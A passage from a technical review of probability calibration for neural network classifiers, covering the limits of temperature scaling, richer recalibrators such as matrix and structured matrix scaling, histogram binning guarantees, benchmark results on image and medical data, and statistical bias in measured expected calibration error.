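This gives the theorem's lower bound. With high probability over the training data, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the scaled ones is at least of order $(1-\alpha-1/k)\ln k$. The bound holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses $T$, so more held-out data would not help. The divergence of uniform guessing also grows like $\ln k$, and Chidambaram and Ge conclude that the scaled network is asymptotically no better than random.

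That conclusion concerns the rate of growth, and it concerns the distance to the true probabilities rather than confidence calibration. A calculation with ten classes and complete overlap shows how much this matters:

| Forecaster | Best $T$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Divergence from the truth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 14 for one class of the pair, 0 for the other nine | 6.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
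| Logits 14 and 7 for the pair, 0 for the other eight | 4.1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Uniform guess | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.61 |

The network in the first row meets the theorem's assumptions, and temperature scaling gives it perfect confidence calibration. Its remaining error is that it splits the other 0.5 of probability evenly among nine classes, when all of it should go to one. The network in the second row gives more informative predictions, because it identifies the most likely alternative. Its divergence is half as large, but the temperature that minimises log loss leaves it overconfident by 19 points.

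The result depends mainly on the assumption that the wrong classes have similar logits. Overlap alone doesn't make a single temperature fail, since the normal distributions in the earlier example overlap everywhere and one temperature still suffices for a linear classifier. To support their assumptions, Chidambaram and Ge report that the highest logit on CIFAR-10 training images averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4. This confirms the large margin but doesn't show that the second-highest logit is close to the rest. They also found that the margin barely changed at random points around the training images, though they acknowledge that a proper justification would need much more.

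The training method that succeeds in their theory is a variant of *Mixup*, which trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs and averages their labels with the same weights. For example, the midpoint between an example of class 1 and one of class 2 gets the label "half class 1, half class 2". Many such averages fall into the shared region, so the network learns to give both classes a substantial probability there. For inputs with $d$ features, the proof requires averages of $d+1$ examples and further assumptions, such as a large distance between classes that don't overlap. The divergence then stays below a constant for any number of classes, but that constant may not be small, so the proof doesn't establish good calibration.

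The theorem also doesn't show that retraining is necessary. For the network in the first row, a recalibration function could replace each class's logit with the sum of its own logit and its partner's. Both classes in the pair would then have a logit of 14 and a probability of almost exactly 0.5. This correction is linear in the logits, but it isn't temperature scaling.

Chidambaram and Ge also trained image networks until they fitted the training data, without the usual regularisation. They created extra overlap by pairing up the classes and switching some of the training labels to the partner class. These are their test log losses, next to that of a uniform guess:

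| Data | Switched labels | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | Mixup | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup also had a much lower ECE in most settings (7% against 23% on CIFAR-10 with correct labels), but a higher one on SVHN with correct labels (9% against 7%).

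However, the temperatures in these experiments were probably far from optimal. A very high temperature turns every forecast into a uniform guess, so the best temperature can't have a higher loss than uniform guessing on the held-out data, and it shouldn't do much worse on similar test data. Yet on CIFAR-100 the scaled networks did much worse than uniform guessing, even with correct labels. In all nine image settings, scaling lowered the log loss by 8% to 10%, which is roughly what a temperature of 1.1 would do for an extremely overconfident network. Chidambaram and Ge followed Guo and colleagues' code, which Berta and colleagues later found sometimes failed to converge. Its developers have since fixed it. The experiments therefore show that Mixup beats a badly fitted temperature, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with the best one.

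### Larger families of corrections

Several recalibrators also minimise log loss on held-out data but choose from more functions than temperature scaling. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own multiplier and intercept. *Matrix scaling* replaces the logits $z$ by $Wz+b$, where $W$ is a full matrix, so that the logit of one class can affect the probability of another. *Dirichlet calibration* applies the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. The number of parameters grows quickly:

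| Method | Parameters for $K$ classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | $K^2+K$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

The larger linear families can change which class has the highest probability. According to Mattei and Loureiro, temperature scaling is the only linear recalibration method that never does. An engineer who uses another linear method has to check accuracy again.

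For two classes, *isotonic regression* replaces the linear formula with the non-decreasing function of the forecast that has the lowest loss on the held-out data. Suppose five held-out examples, in order of their forecasts, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression gives both the average of their outcomes, and the new forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. It can produce the staircase-shaped correction that logistic regression needed in the earlier example, which no temperature could produce. But it can't produce a correction that falls and then rises, and it easily outputs probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have an infinite log loss if they turn out wrong. With more classes, the usual approach is to fit one such function per class.

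### Histogram binning and its guarantee

*Histogram binning* goes further and doesn't even require the correction to be increasing. To recalibrate confidence, the engineer sorts the held-out examples by confidence, cuts them into $B$ bins of equal size, and replaces every confidence in a bin by the fraction of correct predictions there. This too minimises a proper score. If a bin contains $n_b$ examples with outcomes $y_i$ (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one) and average $\bar y$, then the squared loss of assigning them all the confidence $q$ is

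$$\sum_i (y_i-q)^2=\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2+n_b\,(q-\bar y)^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=\bar y$. Log loss has its minimum at the same value.

The best outputs for the bins are calibrated, as they are for the leaves of a decision tree, so the only source of error is the difference between a bin's held-out accuracy and its true accuracy. We can bound this error without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the data.

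Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove such a bound for yes-or-no outcomes, which include correctness. If a bin has $r$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its observed and true accuracy differ by $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2r\varepsilon^2}$. For all $B$ bins together, the probability of such a miss is at most $2Be^{-2r\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ gives

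$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\delta)}{2r}},\qquad r=\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1.$$

The difficulty in the proof is that the same examples determine both the edges of the bins and the accuracies inside them, so the examples might not be independent. Gupta and Ramdas show that, once the edges are known, the examples strictly between two edges behave like independent draws. Only the examples on the edges have to be left out, which is why $r$ is one less than the bin size. An earlier proof avoided the problem by splitting the data in two. For ten bins, an error of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, it required about 17,500 examples. The new proof requires about 2,900, even though its guarantee covers all bins simultaneously and the old one covered only a random new input.

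The engineer's network might have 5,000 held-out examples:

| Bins | Examples per bin | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Bound for all bins, with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 15 | 333 | 1.6 points | 9.3 points |
| 50 | 100 | 3.0 points | 18.7 points |

The bound is much larger than the standard error because it has to hold for every distribution and for the worst bin. Gupta and Ramdas prove a tighter bound for the average error over all inputs. With 15 bins, that bound is 3.9 points. On a data set of credit card defaults, the actual errors were smaller than the bounds, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew.

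Using fewer bins makes the accuracy estimate for each bin more precise but removes more information. With five bins, the confidence can take only five values, and with one bin, every answer's confidence is the overall accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas suggest about 10 bins for 5,000 examples and 22 for 20,000. The guarantee covers only the confidence, not the probabilities of the other classes, and it requires that new data come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

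Temperature scaling can't have a guarantee of this kind. Gupta and Ramdas cite an earlier theorem showing that, without assumptions about the distribution, the error bound can shrink to zero with more data only if the recalibrator has countably many possible outputs. A scaled network can output any value in a continuous range, and hardly any confidence occurs twice, so we can't estimate the accuracy at each value from the data alone.

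### Excluding the right correction or estimating it badly

The log loss of a fitted recalibrator exceeds that of the best possible one for two reasons:

$$\underbrace{\text{best in the family}-\text{best possible}}_{\text{the family is too small}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{fitted}-\text{best in the family}}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

More held-out data reduces only the second part, the estimation error. For groups A and B, the best temperature leaves 0.044 nats of calibration loss with any amount of data. A correction with both an intercept and a multiplier for the confidence removed this loss completely. With $n$ held-out examples, the estimation error is approximately $1/(2n)$ nats per free parameter, by a standard large-sample approximation that applies when the family contains the right correction. Two parameters fitted on 5,000 examples therefore add only about 0.0002 nats, so adding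 the intercept is clearly worthwhile.

Matrix scaling with ten classes would cost about 0.01 nats by the same approximation. With 100 classes, it has more parameters than there are examples, and the approximation breaks down. Berta and colleagues measured what happens then. These are the changes in test log loss for a small old network (LeNet-5) and a deeper one (ResNet-110), where a negative number is an improvement:

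| Network and data | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | −0.023 | −0.076 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.080 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.149 | −0.150 | −0.146 | −0.149 | −0.155 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.266 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | −0.598 | +35.361 | +0.400 | −0.608 |

On CIFAR-10, a single temperature removes less than a third of the loss that the larger families remove for LeNet-5, but nearly all of it for ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling without a penalty performs very badly for both networks.

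With *structured matrix scaling*, Berta and colleagues try to get the benefits of a large family without this risk. The method first fits a temperature, then adds a multiplier and an intercept for each class and the interactions between classes, with a separate penalty on each group of parameters. The penalties are stronger for larger groups and weaker when there is more held-out data, so with few examples the result stays close to temperature scaling.

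They also compared the methods in 1,365 experiments on tabular data, covering 65 data sets, seven kinds of model and three test splits. The average changes in test log loss were −0.015 for their own implementation of temperature scaling, −0.005 for vector scaling, +0.064 for matrix scaling, −0.009 for Dirichlet calibration and −0.021 for structured matrix scaling. Isotonic regression ranked last on log loss because it predicted some probabilities of zero, but it roughly matched temperature scaling on the Brier score. When they ranked the methods on each data set, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every other method, while temperature scaling was not significantly better than no recalibration.

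The comparison favours the new method somewhat. Because Dirichlet calibration was slow, Berta and colleagues ran it with one fixed penalty, although its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each data set. For most of the models, training had also stopped at the lowest validation log loss, which may have left little for a temperature to correct. Still, the failures of unpenalised matrix scaling are far too large for these choices to explain.

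Guo and colleagues saw matrix scaling overfit in 2017, which helped make temperature scaling the default. The newer results suggest that the overfitting was due more to the lack of a regularization penalty than to the size of the family of recalibrators.

### Does one label per input explain the failures?

Huang and colleagues, who consider proper scores unsuitable for recalibration, give a different explanation. The guarantee for proper scores applies to the average score over all the labels an input could have, but each held-out input has only one observed label. If an image has an 80% chance of being a cat, its observed label is still either "cat" or "dog", and the score is lowest when the predicted probability of that label is 100%. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating the expected score from single labels introduces an error that leads recalibrators to overfit those labels and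 become overconfident. They add that different proper scores can therefore lead to different results. They also mention the mismatch between the family and the true probabilities, but they mainly emphasize the single labels.

Having only one label per input matters if the recalibrator can adjust the output for each input separately, which a recalibrator with few parameters can't do. The score on a single label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected score, and averaging over thousands of inputs removes most of the noise. In a bin with 333 inputs, one label each is enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 1.6 points. Three labels for each of 111 inputs would be no better, and worse if some inputs in the bin are harder than others.

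For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling and matrix scaling minimised the same score with one label per input, but temperature scaling lowered the test loss by 0.6 nats and matrix scaling raised it by 35 nats. The number of parameters can explain this difference, but the number of labels can't, because it was the same for both methods. The number of labels also doesn't explain the calibration errors of 10% for groups A and B and 12% for logistic regression on the overlapping classes, since these remain with unlimited data. Minimising log loss and minimising the Brier score also gave different temperatures for groups A and B, even without estimation error.

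Huang and colleagues propose an objective that compares average forecasts with average outcomes over groups of inputs with similar forecasts. They call a forecast *h-calibrated* if its probability for every event is within $h$ of the true probability given the logits, and they prove that this also bounds the error in canonical calibration. They report better results than earlier recalibrators on standard benchmarks. But histogram binning, which minimises a proper score, also reduces estimation error by pooling the labels of similar inputs.

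## How well does temperature scaling work on data like the data it was fitted on?

Fitting a temperature can leave a calibration error of 10% even with unlimited data, as in the example of groups A and B. On real image classifiers, the measured error after scaling is usually only 1% to 3% when the new images resemble the held-out ones. Nearly all of these measurements are of the confidence, and there is much less evidence about the probabilities of the other classes or about particular groups of inputs.

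### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 15 image classifiers and four text classifiers. They divided each data set into three parts, for training, for fitting the temperature and for testing. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 these parts had 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they had 1.3 million, 25,000 and 25,000. These are four of the 19 results, with ECE measured in 15 bins of equal width:

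| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| Word-averaging network | 20 News (articles on 20 topics) | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.795 | 0.739 |
| Word-averaging network | Reuters (articles on 8 topics) | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.102 | 0.099 |

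Temperature scaling lowered the log loss of all 19 classifiers and the ECE of all but the Reuters network. That exception matters little, because the network was already well calibrated and its ECE rose by only 0.06 percentage points, equivalent to about one of the 2,189 test articles. After scaling, the ECE was between 0.2% and 2.4% for the image classifiers and between 0.9% and 4.1% for the text classifiers.

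The average error can be small even when the error at some confidence levels is large. Guo and colleagues also reported the largest gap in any bin, and scaling increased it for two of the text classifiers, from 14% to 25% on Reuters and from 28% to 45% on film reviews with five grades. They warn that this measure is very sensitive to the choice of bins and unsuited to small test sets, so these two increases may come from bins with only a few predictions.

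In "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image classifiers, although the paper claims it beat all the other methods on images. For the other five, the best method was ahead by at most 0.6 points. Temperature scaling never had the lowest ECE on text. Histogram binning, one of the other methods, was applied to each class separately, which can change the predicted class, and it raised the DenseNet's error rate on ImageNet from 23% to 48%.

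Guo and colleagues also looked for possible causes of the original overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of their ResNets rose as they added layers or widened them. It fell when they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling after the penalty began to hurt accuracy. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training, slightly improved a six-layer network's accuracy but worsened its calibration. They don't claim these relationships are causal.

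### Is miscalibration low-dimensional?

Matrix scaling, which has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100, did badly in the same experiments. It raised the ECE of the ResNet-110 from 16.53% to 25.49% and its error rate from 28% to 39%. It didn't converge on ImageNet. Vector scaling gave almost the same results as a single temperature, and its multipliers were nearly the same for every class. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional".

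The conclusion rests mainly on those nearly constant multipliers, which are good evidence that the classes in these networks didn't need very different temperatures. But vector scaling can't represent a correction in which the logit of one class affects the probability of another. Matrix scaling can, but it overfitted on 100 classes, so its failure there doesn't show whether such corrections were needed. The results on CIFAR-10 are more informative because matrix scaling has only 110 parameters there. For the five networks tested on CIFAR-10, a single temperature did about as well as a full matrix. Matrix scaling had a lower test log loss for two of them and a higher one for three, and no difference was much above 0.005 nats.

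In the later tests by Berta and colleagues, however, a single temperature reduced the log loss of a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 by less than a third as much as richer methods did. Guo and colleagues had also tested a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, but in their tests the richer methods did almost no better than a single temperature. The number of parameters the correction needs therefore depends on more than the architecture.

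Guo and colleagues also predicted that any recalibrator with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small held-out set, even with regularisation. Structured matrix scaling makes this doubtful, because it has about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100 and did slightly better there than temperature scaling. The problem remains without a suitable penalty. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, and matrix scaling again failed to converge.

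Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest treating the last layer of the network as the recalibrator, rather than fitting one separately. They train it together with the rest of the network, on the same data and the same log loss, but with a lower learning rate. Versions of this joint training generally matched or beat the corresponding recalibration methods, although ordinary matrix scaling did better on CIFAR-10. Since both parts of the network minimise the same loss on the same data, the benefit must come from the path that training takes, not from the properness of the loss.

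### Newer networks, before and after scaling

Four years after Guo and colleagues, Minderer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about uncorrected networks. They evaluated 180 image models from 16 families, fitting each temperature on 10,000 images, 20% of the ImageNet validation set, and measuring ECE on the other 40,000 with 100 bins of equal size. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, even before scaling. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that the meaning of "deep neural network" had changed between the two papers, along with the architectures, training methods and test data.

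Differences between the families remained after temperature scaling and were clearer than before. Without scaling, some networks were too confident or not confident enough on average, which obscured the other differences. At the same accuracy, Vision Transformers (ViT), which cut an image into patches and process them with an architecture from language models, had a lower ECE than BiT, a family of ResNets. BiT in turn had a lower ECE than SimCLR, a family of ResNets pretrained without labels. Within most families, the larger networks were more accurate but had a somewhat higher ECE.

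More pretraining data made BiT more accurate but had no consistent effect on its calibration. These are the ECEs after temperature scaling for a small BiT network (R50x1) and one that is twice as deep and three times as wide (R101x3):

| Pretraining images | R50x1 | R101x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The remaining ECE is miscalibration that one temperature couldn't remove, plus some sampling noise, since even a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. The smaller network's 1.85% is close to the 1.86% and 1.99% that Guo and colleagues measured after scaling for their two ImageNet networks. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different bins, but it suggests that the calibration of ResNets after scaling hardly changed between 2017 and 2021.

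A remaining calibration error of this size may matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can either accept a prediction or abstain for a fixed penalty, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. As long as the user abstained on no more than 70% of the images, the more accurate network led to a lower total penalty at every abstention penalty they tried. Other pairs gave similar results, but no pair differed in ECE by more than a few points, so this doesn't mean that an ECE of 16% would be harmless.

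### Underconfident networks

Many current image networks are underconfident, whereas temperature scaling became popular as a fix for overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet, using 10% of the validation images to fit the recalibrators and the rest for testing. The three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older ViT was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%.

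Hekler and colleagues see this as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, who had found that accuracy and calibration improved together. Much of the contradiction disappears after scaling. ConvNeXt's ECE fell to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%, so ConvNeXt was both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had argued for comparing networks after scaling for this reason.

*Label smoothing* is a known cause of underconfidence. It changes the training targets by spreading a little of the labelled class's probability evenly across all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing on ImageNet. Smoothing sometimes improved calibration before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest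 ECE.

A temperature can't fully undo the smoothing. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would turn each true probability $p$ into $0.9p+0.01$. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes and zero for the other eight, its outputs are 0.73, 0.19 and eight times 0.01. Restoring the ratio of 4 to 1 between the two possible classes requires $T\approx0.97$, but removing the total of 0.08 assigned to the impossible classes requires a temperature close to zero. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence in their networks, but they didn't isolate the cause.

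Two more examples come from medical imaging of brain tumours. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates networks trained with label smoothing to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Their fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), the fitted temperatures averaged 0.62. With two classes, a temperature of 0.62 raises a confidence of 90% to 97%.

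| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | Hekler and colleagues |
| ViT-L/16 | Brain scans | 6.2% | 3.1% | *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | Brain scans | 5.8% | 3.5% | *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* |
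| ViT-B/16 | Brain scans | 6.6% | 2.0% | *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* |
| ResNet-50 | Brain scans | 7.2% | 1.6% | *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* |

So a single temperature still removes between about two fifths and five sixths of the ECE in these cases. But it barely helped the Swin Transformer, another of the six ImageNet networks. Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four networks on four sets of medical images. Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The retinal set has more than 100,000 images, so a lack of data can't fully explain the smaller improvements.

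On ImageNet, isotonic regression and smooth curves (splines) calibrated every network better than temperature scaling did, so part of the error that temperature scaling left had a shape that a single temperature can't correct. On the medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods.

### When a lower ECE comes with a worse score

In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs but left the test log loss and Brier score unchanged or slightly worse. The networks were 98% to 99% accurate on the validation images used to fit the temperature. The test images were harder, so the fitted temperature raised the confidences too far.

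These results are compatible because log loss penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence when accuracy is high. The ViT-L/16 was right on about 95.3% of the test scans. If it had given every answer a confidence of 89%, it would have been underconfident by 6.3 points, with a log loss for correctness of 0.215 nats. At 98.5%, it would have been overconfident by 3.2 points, a calibration error about half as large, but its log loss would have been almost the same, at 0.212 nats.

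Mattei and Loureiro's suggestion to forbid temperatures below 1 would have prevented this damage, but it would also have blocked the large improvements for the other underconfident networks. A better safeguard is to fit the temperature on held-out data as difficult as the data the network will face. When the two sets match, the fitted temperature usually works on the new data too. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports this for vision tasks, and uses the difference between calibrated models' confidences on a problem to estimate which model is more likely to be right.

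### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, classifies an image by computing its similarity, between −1 and 1, to a short description of each class. Even before any recalibration, it uses a temperature to turn these similarities into probabilities. If two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, the confidence is 52% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.05. Whether such a model is over- or underconfident therefore depends heavily on the temperature that comes with it.

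That may be why reports about these models differ. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, while *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes both CLIP and the similar SigLIP as underconfident. That paper fits the temperature without labels, by bringing the model's probabilities as close as possible to those of another classifier. The argument from proper scores doesn't apply to this fit, because its target is the other classifier's forecasts, not the actual outcomes. If the other classifier is overconfident, the fitted model will tend to be too.

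*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) uses temperature scaling to correct the miscalibration that arises when a vision-language model adjusts its text prompt for each test image. The paper reports a favourable balance between accuracy and calibration error, but only for classification tasks.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), however, reports a negative result for temperature scaling on degraded images. Its explanation is that scaling can't create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. This is true, but calibration doesn't require such a signal, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would be enough. A recalibrator with an intercept could do that, but a single temperature usually can't, because it can make all confidences equal only by pushing them up to 100% or down to $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

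### A benchmark with proper scores

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, applied dozens of recalibration methods to predictions from 1,791 combinations of model and data set. It ranked the methods by its main measure, the reduction in Brier score on test data. Unlike ECE, this measure also penalises methods that discard information, as binning does.

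They summarise the results as win rates. A method's win rate is the share of rival methods it beats, averaged over experiments, and leaving the model alone counts as a method. On the multiclass vision data, leaving the model alone had a win rate below 0.2, while structured matrix scaling had a win rate of almost 0.95. On two-class tabular data with classical models such as random forests, leaving the model alone had a win rate of about 0.5, and the best method reached only about 0.6. Recalibration is worthwhile for image networks, but for the classical models there was often little to correct.

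Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were barely better than a single temperature overall. Vector scaling and the two structured methods, which add carefully chosen penalties to vector and matrix scaling, ranked in the top three. Binning methods did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. A paper that reports only ECE could therefore recommend a method that makes the forecasts worse.

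The vision part has only 41 experiments, and it isn't independent of the earlier results because it reuses predictions from Hekler and colleagues and from a widely used older collection. Also, a win rate measures how often a method wins, but not by how much.

### Which kind of calibration does scaling achieve?

All the ECEs above measure the calibration of the confidence. Arad and Rosset, in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025), also describe temperature scaling as consistently strong on this measure in particular. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) lists confidence calibration and class-wise calibration as the two common substitutes for canonical calibration.

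For canonical calibration, we can at least find a lower limit on what scaling leaves behind. If a richer recalibrator reaches a lower expected log loss than temperature scaling does, the difference is calibration loss that the temperature failed to remove. The results of Berta and colleagues for structured matrix scaling give these limits:

| Network | Data | Calibration loss left by the temperature, at least |
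|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 0.006 nats |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.006 nats |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.057 nats |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 0.139 nats |

The last figure is about as large as the calibration loss of the spam filter that gave a probability of 95% when 80% of the messages were spam. The ResNet's known remaining calibration loss is small, but the true loss could be larger if structured matrix scaling also misses some of it. The networks' confidences may still be well calibrated, because the error can lie entirely in how a network divides the rest of the probability among the classes it didn't predict.

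Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class, so it can't correct a network that overestimates one class and underestimates another. Minderer and colleagues repeated their comparison with several kinds of ECE, including class-wise ECE. Some rankings changed, but the same model families still had the best combinations of accuracy and calibration. This is evidence about which networks are better, but it doesn't show whether any of them is calibrated for each class.

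The ECE of 3.1% on the brain scans doesn't show whether the confidence is calibrated for each diagnosis, because ECE groups predictions by confidence and ignores the diagnosis. The sensitivities and F1 scores in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* imply that the ViT-L/16 is right in over 99% of its diagnoses of glioma and about 88% of its diagnoses of meningioma, two types of tumour. Scaling doesn't change the predictions, so these frequencies hold at any temperature. To be calibrated for both diagnoses, the confidence would have to be about 11 points lower on average for meningioma than for glioma.

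The same problem arises with groups of patients. Suppose two hospitals send equal numbers of scans. Among answers with 80% confidence, 85% are right at the first hospital and 75% at the second, and the errors balance in the same way at every other confidence level. Confidence calibration then holds exactly for the two hospitals together, and with two classes the best single temperature is 1. But at each hospital, the 80% confidence is off by 5 points. Temperatures of 0.80 for the first hospital and 1.26 for the second would correct it. An engineer can find this error only by measuring calibration separately for each hospital. With 1,000 answers at 80% confidence from each, the standard error of each measured accuracy would be about 1.3 points.

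The best temperature also depends on what counts as the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, which records how people's answers were distributed for each CIFAR-10 test image. The best temperatures for matching these distributions were 26% to 32% higher than those fitted to the usual single labels, though using the lower temperatures raised the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. If the single labels were random draws from people's answers, minimising log loss would give the same temperature in both cases, apart from sampling noise. The difference suggests that the single labels vary less than people's answers do, because an image that confuses some people still gets the correct label. A confidence of 80% after scaling to the single labels therefore estimates how often the network matches those labels, which may differ from the share of people who would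 agree with the network.

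## Can the measured calibration errors be trusted?

After temperature scaling, most image classifiers had an ECE of 1% to 3%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would often get an ECE of about 1% on test sets as large as those used, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. Binning can also make the ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out.

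### A calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, and we sort $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins with $n/M$ predictions each. If the true accuracy in a bin is about $p$, the observed accuracy differs from it by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{n}}.$$

ECE averages the absolute gaps, so a positive gap in one bin can't offset a negative gap in another. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$ standard deviations. Hence

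$$E[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 test images, 15 bins and an accuracy near 80%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.2%, and about 95% of test sets would give a value between 0.8% and 1.7%. A measured ECE of 1.5% would therefore be no evidence of miscalibration.

The noise matters less when the true error is large. If the confidence is off by the same amount in every bin, the same calculation gives:

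| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

Putting overall accuracy into the formula for equal bins gives an upper estimate of the expected ECE, because unequal bin sizes and differences in accuracy between bins both reduce the noise. A bin with $n_m$ predictions and accuracy $p_m$ adds about $0.8\sqrt{n_m p_m(1-p_m)}/n$ to the expected ECE. If 90% of the 10,000 predictions fell into one bin and the other 14 bins shared the rest equally, all with an accuracy near 80%, the expected ECE would be 0.7%. With 15 equal bins, ten at 95% accuracy and five at 50%, it would be 1.0%, even though overall accuracy is still 80%.

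Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.26% for their ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 after scaling. The network was right about 72% of the time on 10,000 test images, for which the formula gives 1.4% noise. The noise was probably lower because their bins had equal width, but it could still account for much of the 1.26%, though not for the 16.53% measured before scaling. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 images and 100 equal bins. The formula then gives up to 1.6% noise for a network with 80% accuracy, so the 1.85% they measured for a small BiT network could be mostly noise.

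Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took the distribution of confidences from a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and drew outcomes with exactly those probabilities, so the true calibration error was zero. Over a million simulations of 200 examples each, the measured error was consistently well above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a version of ECE with squared gaps has an unavoidable bias of this kind, which becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small compared with the number of examples.

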